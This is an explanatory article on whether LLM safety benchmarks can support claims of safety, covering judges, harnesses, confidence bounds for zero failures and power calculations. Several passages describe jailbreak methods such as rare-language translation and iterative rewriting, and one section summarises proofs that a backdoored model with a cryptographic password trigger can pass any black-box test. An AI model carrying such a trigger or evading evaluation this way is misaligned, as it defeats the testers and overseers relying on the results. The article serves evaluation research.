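# Validity of LLM Safety Benchmarks: Statistical Power, Positive Controls, and Static versus Adaptive Attacks

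## What does a safety benchmark measure, and what can make its result misleading?

A safety benchmark is a collection of test requests for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers send the requests to the model and count how often it does something it should refuse, such as helping with a fraud or writing malware. Developers publish the counts when they release a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for decisions about oversight, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. How much a low count shows about a model's safety depends on how the count was produced, which is easiest to see by following one test item from the request to the score.

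### From one request to a score

AdvBench, a test suite introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), includes a request for a letter that makes false accusations against somebody to their employer. Many models refuse such a request in plain English, so testers use attacks to try to get past the refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the request into a language that is rare in training data, then translated the answer back into English. Under this attack, Vicuna, one of the three models, did not write the letter and responded with a single garbled sentence that was in effect a translation of the request.

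A *judge* then decides whether the response counts as a failure of the model. The judge can be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. The simplest judge in this experiment looked for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none. That rule counts the garbled sentence as a success. A stricter judge, a language model with written scoring instructions, also rated how specific and convincing each answer was.

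The last step is to calculate the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of tested requests for which the judge decided that the attack produced the forbidden behaviour. For the translation attack on Vicuna, the ASR was 100% under the phrase rule and 6% under the stricter judge. Across all three models, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses and found that 31 merely translated the request.

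The *harness* is everything between the test item and the recorded number: the prompts, the calls to the model, any tools, the code that reads the reply, the judge and the rule for combining results. That last rule can change the result even when the model stays the same. Some studies let the attacker try each request many times and count the attack as successful if any try works. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. An ASR therefore needs a stated *trial unit*, which may be a single response, a prompt or a whole attack campaign.

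### How large the common suites are

The public suites are small. Zou and colleagues describe AdvBench as 500 harmful instructions, though Kaur and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) both give its size as 520. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, but 110 of them involve images, and papers that test text models usually mean the other 400 when they refer to HarmBench. StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), has 313 prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic so that testers can also detect a model that refuses everything. The suites also overlap. AdvBench supplied 18% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and HarmBench and an earlier competition supplied another 27%, so a model's results on these suites are not fully independent.

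Many papers use only part of a benchmark, because some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues used one such subset, 50 AdvBench requests that an earlier team had selected by removing near-duplicates.

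### Attacks and attackers

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while working on the user's harmless task. The two need different tests, and the suites above mainly cover jailbreaks.

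A *threat model* sets out what the tester is worried about. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give it three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as available information and resources. They argue that an attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of an underlying probability, and that two ASRs are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are. Comparisons between ASRs often have the same flaw as a drug trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other, but the flaw is harder to see.

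A *static attack set* is a list of attacks that the tester fixed before examining the system under test. An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to the defence's design or the system's answers. The difference mattered for R2D2, a defence that trained a model against one automated attack. Beyer and colleagues note that the model held up fairly well against other attacks that steered it towards the same opening phrase, but remained vulnerable to an attack in which a second language model kept rewriting the request based on the first model's replies.

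### Four failures, then none

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 harmful prompts against model A and records 4 failures, an attack success rate (ASR) of 4%. It then runs the same prompts against the successor, model B, and records 0 failures. This result has four possible explanations, so it does not by itself show that B is safe, or even safer than A.

B may be safe, or the test may have been too small to reveal a failure. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred will still get through 100 independent prompts without a failure 37% of the time. The harness may also have been unable to register a failure, perhaps because a formatting error cut B's answers short or the judge misread B's style. Running a *positive control*, a case known to contain the failure, can check for this. Finally, the attacks may have been weaker than those a real attacker would use, for instance because B's developers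 had trained it on the published list. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the score alone is not enough to tell which apply.

To assess the second explanation, the laboratory needs to know B's true failure rate, meaning the rate over all the prompts of this kind that it might have drawn. The 100 prompts give only an estimate. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. For A's 4 failures in 100, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 9.9%. For B, only the top of the range, called the *upper confidence bound*, is in doubt.

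A difference between two models is *statistically significant* if a difference at least that large would occur rarely, by convention less than one time in twenty, when the models are equally good. In the example, A and B disagree on four prompts, and all four disagreements favour B. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. That is more often than one time in twenty, so the drop from 4 to 0 is not significant.

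*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size. A test with low power will usually miss such an effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Testers can also calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

### Four kinds of validity

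Chance is only one reason a conclusion can be wrong. Social scientists traditionally distinguish four kinds of validity, and each has a counterpart in benchmarking.

*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data support the claim that a difference exists. In 2024, OpenAI researchers claimed that the company's reasoning models, such as o1, were better than rivals at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a published chart. On XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, o1 responded properly to about 232 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 222. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so the XSTest result does not establish that o1 was better at answering harmless requests.

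*Internal validity* concerns whether the supposed cause produced the difference. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that hides it in a fictional story. Rewriting won by 64% to 32%, but after a change in the rules it lost by 16% to 66%. The change altered both the number of answers the attacks could collect and the number of separate searches rewriting could start, and the researchers note that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

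A safety benchmark has *construct validity* if its score measures the thing it is named after. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives an example from Chouldechova and colleagues in which a prompt set classed a request for tips on adult dating apps as harmful. A model that answers this request has done nothing unsafe, but its attack success rate (ASR) rises.

*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may look much more like the benchmark prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

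### Where error enters

In March 2025, Beyer and colleagues wrote the broadest critique of this pipeline. They divide it into datasets, attack algorithms and response evaluation, and find problems with all three. The datasets are small, as the counts above show, and consist mostly of short, repetitive, single-turn requests in English. Some requests are ambiguous, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in certain countries.

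Small choices in the second stage can change the ASR by a surprising amount. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, begins each reply with an invisible whitespace token. Beyer and colleagues ran a well-known automated attack on 100 HarmBench prompts and reached an ASR of 91% when their code allowed for that token, but 63% when it didn't. On a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same attack scored between 71% and 85% depending on the chat template, the numerical precision and the filter for impossible inputs. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the ASR to 47%. A careful researcher could make any of these choices in good faith. If the laboratory in the example had changed its template between testing A and testing B, that alone might account for four failures.

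At the third stage, most academic tests took only the model's most probable answer, whereas real users receive answers that vary from one try to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates can change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge works by matching phrases. Beyer and colleagues later ran two popular judges over 5,269,564 responses, and the two ASRs differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models.

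Disagreement on that scale can distort comparisons between models because it does not affect them all equally. On StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, an automated judge scored o1 almost nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a highly significant lead. With human judges, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the lead was no longer significant. These significance levels are rough, since Beyer and colleagues read the automated scores off a chart and used a test that treats the two models' answers as independent samples, although both models faced the same prompts. The narrowing of the gap is therefore more informative than the change in significance. Beyer and colleagues still accept the OpenAI paper's overall finding because it rests on larger internal datasets.

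They also argue for small benchmarks. Attacks are expensive to run, cheap experiments let academic groups take part, and 50 prompts are enough when an attack succeeds on nearly all of them. This is a reasonable defence of a small benchmark in a paper that reports many successful attacks, but it does little to justify one when a laboratory reports none.

Later work has confirmed much of the critique, most directly the part about judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. It shares an author with the paper by Beyer and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent check. The humans also labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges raise false alarms,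 which inflate an ASR, but it provides little evidence of how often they miss real failures, which is the error that matters for model B's zero.

Two groups have found that testing a model with one answer per prompt can miss safety failures. Chouldechova and colleagues, at Microsoft, sent Llama 2 harmful prompts with no attack and drew 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, 83% of the prompts produced at least one failure. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary setting. In their main benchmark, Llama 2 had answered 50 unmodified requests once each, and none of their three judges recorded a failure. When it answered each request 100 times, the phrase rule counted at least one failure on all 50 requests and the strictest judge on 25. One researcher's informal reading put the share of requests with a failure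 at about 42%. Llama 2 is an old and small model, the team did not repeat the full experiment, and nobody has validated the strictest judge for this use. But the two more cautious counts suggest that a model with no recorded failures on 50 requests could still give a harmful answer to nearly half of them.

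## What does a result of zero failures show?

Model B had no failures on 100 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get the same result about nine times out of ten, so the result does little to show whether Model B never fails or fails at that rate. It is evidence against high failure rates, because a model that failed often would almost certainly have failed at least once in 100 prompts.

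### The upper bound for zero failures

Suppose that a model fails on each prompt with probability *p*, independently of the other prompts. It passes one prompt with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to exactly 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

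upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If B fails on none of 100 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 2.95%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the equation reduces to *np* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit one of its examples, a contrast agent that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, so on this evidence alone the new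 agent could cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one. By the 1990s surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

*False certification* is a clean result for a model whose true failure rate is unacceptable. Its probability is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the unacceptable rate. If the laboratory regards a 1% failure rate as unacceptable, a model with that rate will still pass a 50-prompt test about 60% of the time. The last column of this table gives the same probability for other test sizes.

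| Prompts, all passed | One-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Two-sided 95% bound | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 36.6% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.71% | 0.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.18% | under 0.1% |

The 520-prompt row matches AdvBench in size, and the 2,100-prompt row matches the largest suite that Kaur examined. AdvBench is very likely to detect at least one failure in a model that fails on 1% of prompts. But Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and the smaller StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

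The two-sided column uses the formula 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero failures, no error is possible at the lower end, because no failure rate lies below zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval then gives 97.5% confidence rather than 95%. A laboratory can report either the one-sided or the two-sided bound if it says which it used, but a comparison between models should use the same kind for both. The interval for model A, from 1.1% to 9.9%, was two-sided, so the comparable range for B is 0% to 3.6%. A failure rate of 2% or 3% would fit both models.

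Bounds also become too pessimistic when people combine them, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a benchmark covers ten kinds of harm with 50 prompts each, and a model passes them all. The bound for each category is 5.8%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 5.8%. But a model that bad in every category would be extremely unlikely to pass every prompt. Treating the test as 500 independent prompts gives a bound of 0.6% on the model's average failure rate across the ten categories. The laboratory can report 0.6% for the average but not for any single category, because all the risk might be in one of them.

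### Where earlier knowledge comes in

To calculate the probability that B's failure rate is below 3%, one has to start with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the result. A 95% upper bound of 3% is calculated without a prior, so it doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters more than usual when the count is zero. A prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely leads almost exactly to the rule of three, with 3/(*n* + 1) in place of 3/*n*. Other priors that are also meant to be neutral give lower figures. After ten clean trials, the upper 95% point ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which neutral prior is used. All of these priors are unrealistic for a new contrast agent, because they give even odds that the failure rate is above 50%.

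They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they assume that the new product probably resembles the old one, with an expected risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The 167 clean cases then lower the upper 95% point to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. The upper 95% point never rises above 0.4% when they vary the strength of this prior over a wide range.

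This argument is good in medicine, where the old agent had a long record, but it is harder to apply to model B. The closest equivalent to the old agent is model A, and B may differ from A in unmeasured ways. The developer also has an interest in choosing a favourable prior. The rule of three is crude, but it doesn't require readers to trust anyone's opinion about the model, and readers who have the two counts can apply a different prior.

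The upper bound is not always the cautious choice, either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of that rate. Similarly, a laboratory that assumes the highest plausible rate of false alarms for its judge could dismiss a real failure too easily.

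### How much a clean result should change a belief

In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur uses the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether B fails 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. The probability of zero failures in 100 prompts is 36.6% if the rate is 1% and 60.6% if it is 0.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the higher one at 38%.

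In general, if *p* is the rate that worries the laboratory and *rp* is a lower, acceptable rate, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

A value near 1 means the result provides almost no evidence either way, and a value near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable rate. Kaur sets *r* to 0.5 because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.07 for a worrying rate of 1% and 0.77 for a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000. A ratio of 0.77 would lower the probability that the worrying rate is the true one from 50% to 43%. A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer harms because it is likely under either rate.

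The formula can also be used to calculate how many prompts a model must pass without a failure to shift the odds by a chosen amount. Kaur tabulates these numbers for a series of increasingly strong claims. Each column is a different failure rate that would be worrying, and each cell is the number of independent prompts that the model must pass.

| What the developer may claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
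|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds have moved towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have moved by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have moved by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

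With 100 prompts, model B's developer can claim only the upper bound on the failure rate. HarmBench's 400 text behaviours are enough to keep false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1 in 100, and AdvBench is large enough to support a factor-of-10 claim at that rate. At 1 in 10,000, none of the suites Kaur examined supports any claim beyond the upper bound.

The table uses "safety" in a narrow sense. A factor-of-10 shift in the first column is a shift from a failure rate of 1 in 100 towards 1 in 200. For a harm as serious as help with a weapon, 1 in 200 may be no more acceptable than 1 in 100.

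### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur argues that whether zero failures or a single failure is stronger evidence depends on the failure rate considered worrying, although people often assume that a single failure outweighs any number of passes. For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, the two results are equally strong evidence when that rate is 0.13%. Zero failures is stronger evidence at higher rates, and a single failure is stronger at lower ones. The rate at which they are equal is approximately ln(1/*r*)/[2*n*(1 − *r*)], so it is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, *n*. For 100 prompts with the same *r*, it is about 0.7%.

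The claim is correct but easy to misread. In 520 prompts, a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures on average, and a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it is evidence for the lower one, and zero failures is stronger evidence for the same rate. Kaur notes that a single failure switches which rate it favors at twice the crossing rate, here about 0.27%. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with zero failures the stronger evidence, only between 0.13% and 0.27%. Her examples of zero failures being stronger evidence than one failure, at rates of 0.5% and 1%, both lie outside that range.

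Suppose the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the alternative is half that. Zero failures on 520 prompts would shift the odds between the two rates by less than 0.3%, whereas a single failure would nearly double the odds of the higher rate. It can't more than double them, because the higher rate predicts exactly twice as many failures. For a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate, model A's four failures in 100 multiply the odds of the higher rate by about ten. Model B's zero failures divide those odds by less than two, so the laboratory has learned much more about A than about B on this pair of hypotheses.

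A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of producing the harmful output. Zero failures can't show that it is incapable, however many prompts were tested, because a model that rarely produces the output could pass them all. For harms that need to happen only once, whether the model is capable may matter more than how often it fails.

### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

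The figures in the ladder depend on which two rates are compared. For a worrying rate of 1%, a tenfold shift needs about 2,280 clean prompts when the acceptable rate is nine-tenths as high, 458 when it is half as high, and about 255 when it is a tenth as high. If the acceptable rate is zero, the requirement falls to 230, and the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula for false certification. The positive findings, such as whether AdvBench supports a tenfold claim, are therefore sensitive to the acceptable rate chosen. The negative finding depends much less on this choice, because at a worrying rate of 1 in 10,000, even the comparison with a perfectly safe model needs about 23,000 clean prompts for a tenfold shift.

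The size of the shift the laboratory needs depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory, under which the likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1/(*L* × *O*). Here *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and *O* is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. With *L* = 100 and even odds, the target is 0.01, the last row of the ladder. The number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of *L*, so even a large disagreement about *L* has a much smaller effect on the number required. Raising *L* from 100 to 10,000 doubles the requirement at a 1% rate, from 915 prompts to about 1,830.

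Disagreements about the starting odds can greatly change how many clean prompts are needed. A developer who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the model is unsafe, and accepts *L* = 100, gets a target of 1 and needs no test. A regulator who starts with even odds needs 915 clean prompts. Both must state their starting odds to use the rule, but it doesn't settle who is right.

Both the upper bound and the ladder assume that the prompts are independent, which is the most generous assumption. If B's 100 prompts were ten wordings of each of ten requests, and B always treated the ten wordings alike, the laboratory would effectively have run ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 3%. Real suites fall between these two extremes, and correlation among their prompts always makes zero failures weaker evidence of safety.

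Kaur also assumes that a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent trials. Zero failures in that many trials would shift the odds by less than a factor of two if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She argues that developers would need some other kind of evidence for a harm that rare, though she doesn't claim that any particular harm is. Her limit of 100,000 may be too low. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to make models misbehave. But many such conversations reuse the same ideas, so the number of independent trials is far smaller.

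If the judge wrongly marks one in 1,000 safe responses as a failure, a test of 100,000 trials will record about 100 failures even if the model is perfectly safe. The laboratory would have to check each of these by hand before it could report zero failures, and it would also need to know that the judge wasn't missing real ones.

### What developers publish

A reader can calculate these bounds only if the developer publishes the counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025, including the reports on GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. She found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the nine documents gave the information needed to judge how far the trials depended on one another. She describes the review as preliminary and plans to publish the full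 audit separately.

The only complete result appears to be in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which implies a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card counts prompts rather than responses. Users receive individual responses, and the share of those that were harmful can't be calculated from the card.

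Later documents vary in whether they report counts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. From this, a reader can calculate an upper bound of 2.0% on the failure rate, if the requests were independent. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of rule-breaking requests, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. A margin is better than a bare percentage, but it doesn't replace the count, because the implied count depends on how the margin is defined. If 0.29 is the half-width of a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 5,600 independent responses, and if it is a single standard error, to about 1,460. The usual formula for such margins is also unreliable at zero failures, because it gives a margin of zero however small the test was.

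Some of the most important null results are reported in words rather than numbers. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic wrote of its safeguards against cyberattacks: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." It used almost the same sentence about Claude Fable 5.1. To calculate a bound from such a statement, a reader needs to know how many independent attempts were made and what counted as one attempt.

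Gray Swan states the unit beside its headline scores. For chemical and biological misuse, the score is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. For cheating by AI agents, it is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The unit affects how much zero failures can show. If an agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, then no cheating in 25 scenarios gives an upper bound of 11% on its cheating rate, however many times the testers repeat each one.

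### Failures that a test rarely triggers

The bounds above apply to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that zero failures in a test places no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test prompts to the prompts users send. A model might fail only on inputs that are almost absent from the test but very common in use.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this point into a set of theorems about *black-box* testing, in which the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. One illustration is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, bought by somebody who lives where it snows most of the year. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

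- The model behaves differently only on certain *trigger* inputs, and a randomly drawn test prompt is a trigger with probability at most ε.
- In real use, an input is a trigger with probability at least δ, which is larger than ε.
- On every other input, the model behaves exactly like a safe one.
- The tester draws prompts independently and never sees the inputs that real users send.

If *m* test prompts contain no trigger, the safe and unsafe models produce the same results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. When triggers are as common as the first assumption allows, the probability of drawing none is (1 − ε)^*m*, the same formula as for false certification. Any method of estimating the risk in real use will have an average error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m* on at least one of the two models. Here *L* is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others,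 on a scale from 0 to 1, not Kaur's cost ratio. Suppose triggers make up 1 in 1,000 test prompts and half of real inputs, and cause harm every time. After 100 test prompts, the estimate will be off by an average of at least 11 percentage points for at least one of the models. The tester needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger.

Srivastava proves that adapting each prompt to the earlier answers doesn't help the tester with some models. In these models the triggers are scattered at random, so the answers give no information about where the next one is. But triggers scattered in this way are, on average, just as rare in real use as in the test. The guaranteed error is therefore at most a quarter of ε, or 0.025 percentage points in the example, which few people would worry about.

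Srivastava uses cryptography to get a model that looks safe to every tester and is harmful in every real use. The trigger becomes something like a password, which the model checks with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Only the people who deploy the model hold the key. A tester with any realistic computing power would almost never find a valid password. This result depends on such functions existing, which cryptographers widely assume but haven't proved. It also fails if the tester can run the function, since the tester could then make valid passwords.

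The theorems therefore show that black-box testing can't guarantee the absence of rare triggered behaviour, but not that such behaviour is common. Srivastava says that the models in the proofs are worst cases and that ordinary training may not produce such models. A real trigger might also change a model's behaviour on similar inputs, which the third assumption rules out.

Srivastava proposes getting around the limit with probes that read the model's internal state. The idea is reasonable, but the paper's formula for correcting a probe's mistakes doesn't hold in general. If a probe is right 90% of the time, 1% of inputs contain triggers, and every trigger input causes harm, the formula gives an average harm on trigger inputs of about 9% instead of 100%.

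If testers can guess the trigger, they can more simply include it in more of the prompts. For example, if they suspect snow, or a language that is rare in the test set, they can raise its share of the test from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. They then need 29 prompts rather than about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. This doesn't work for a secret password or a condition that nobody thought to include.

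## How small a difference between two models can a benchmark detect?

The laboratory also wants to know whether model B is safer than model A. This is harder than putting an upper bound on B's failure rate, because A's rate is uncertain too. Kaur points out that a suite can be large enough to bound one model's rate and still be far too small to compare two models. Before running any prompts, a laboratory can check whether its suite is large enough for the comparison by calculating the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a stated power.

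### Two models on separate prompts

Suppose that each model answers its own *n* prompts, drawn at random from the same population, and that the true failure rates are *p*A and *p*B. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the result of one prompt has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average over *n* prompts has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the *standard error* of the observed difference, the typical size of its chance error, is:

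SE = √{[*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)]/*n*}

In a large sample, the observed difference follows roughly a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the true difference. If the models were equally good, it would land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, which makes 1.96 the threshold for significance. But a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its centre 20% of the time. This gives:

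MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.80 × SE

For two models that each fail about 4% of the time, with 100 prompts each, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the MDE is 7.8 points, but a 4% failure rate can fall by at most 4 points. Setting one model's rate to zero in the formula lowers the MDE to 5.5 points, which is still too large. So 100 prompts per model can't give 80% power to detect any improvement on a 4% failure rate, even a drop to zero. The MDE is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

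### Two models on the same prompts

The laboratory gave both models the same 100 prompts, so it can compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts that both models passed or both failed don't show which model is better. *McNemar's test*, published in 1947, therefore uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one.

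To get the MDE, score each prompt +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the failure rates, δ. The squared score is 1 for each disagreement and 0 for every other prompt, so its average is the *disagreement rate*, *d*, and the variance of the score is *d* − δ². Since δ² is usually tiny, testers can leave it out:

MDE ≈ 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

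*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) proposes this formula for testing whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. Leaving out δ² overstates the variance, so the formula is slightly conservative. A tester has to guess *d* before the test, then check the guess against the results. Zhuang and colleagues couldn't make this check in their pilot study because they hadn't kept the result for each question.

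The table gives the MDE in percentage points. The difference between two failure rates can't exceed the disagreement rate, so in two cells no possible difference would reach 80% power.

| Shared prompts | *d* = 2% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 520 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 2,100 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

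Pairing helps when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. The disagreement rate is *p*A + *p*B minus twice the rate at which both fail, so shared failures lower it and reduce the noise in the comparison. Suppose one model fails on 20% of 400 prompts and another on 15%. On separate prompts, the MDE is about 7.5 points. On the same prompts, if both models fail on 13% of them, the disagreement rate is 9% and the MDE falls to 4.2 points. If the failures are statistically independent, *d* − δ² equals the variance for separate prompts, and pairing does not lower the MDE.

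Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, since the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models. Pairing works well for tests of ability, where models get many of the same questions wrong, but it helps less with rare safety failures. Model B had no failures, so it shared none with Model A, and pairing adds nothing to the comparison of 4 failures against 0.

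### Four against zero, worked exactly

When there are few disagreements, the laboratory can calculate exact probabilities instead of using the bell curve. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the models are equally good. For 4 against 0, it is 0.125, the one in eight found earlier. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.12. Five disagreements in the same direction would give 0.063 and six would give 0.031, so the laboratory needs at least six for a significant result.

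Suppose that A's true failure rate is 4% and that B never fails. The probability that A fails on six or more of 100 prompts is about 21%, so a laboratory that had completely removed a 4% failure rate would miss the improvement about four times out of five. It would need about 200 prompts for 80% power. With 100 prompts, it would have 80% power only if the failure rate it had removed was at least about 8%.

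Low power also distorts significant results. In this example, the result is significant only when A fails on at least 6% of the prompts, so every significant result overstates the true 4-point improvement by at least half.

The normal approximation gives the wrong result here. The large-sample version of McNemar's test squares the difference between the two counts of disagreements and divides by their sum. For 4 against 0 this gives 16/4 = 4, or a *p*-value of 0.046, so the laboratory would report a significant improvement. The exact *p*-value is 0.125, which is not significant. A normal curve fits poorly because four disagreements can split between the two models in only five ways. The approximation works better for planning, where the MDE formula gives a requirement of 196 prompts, close to the exact answer.

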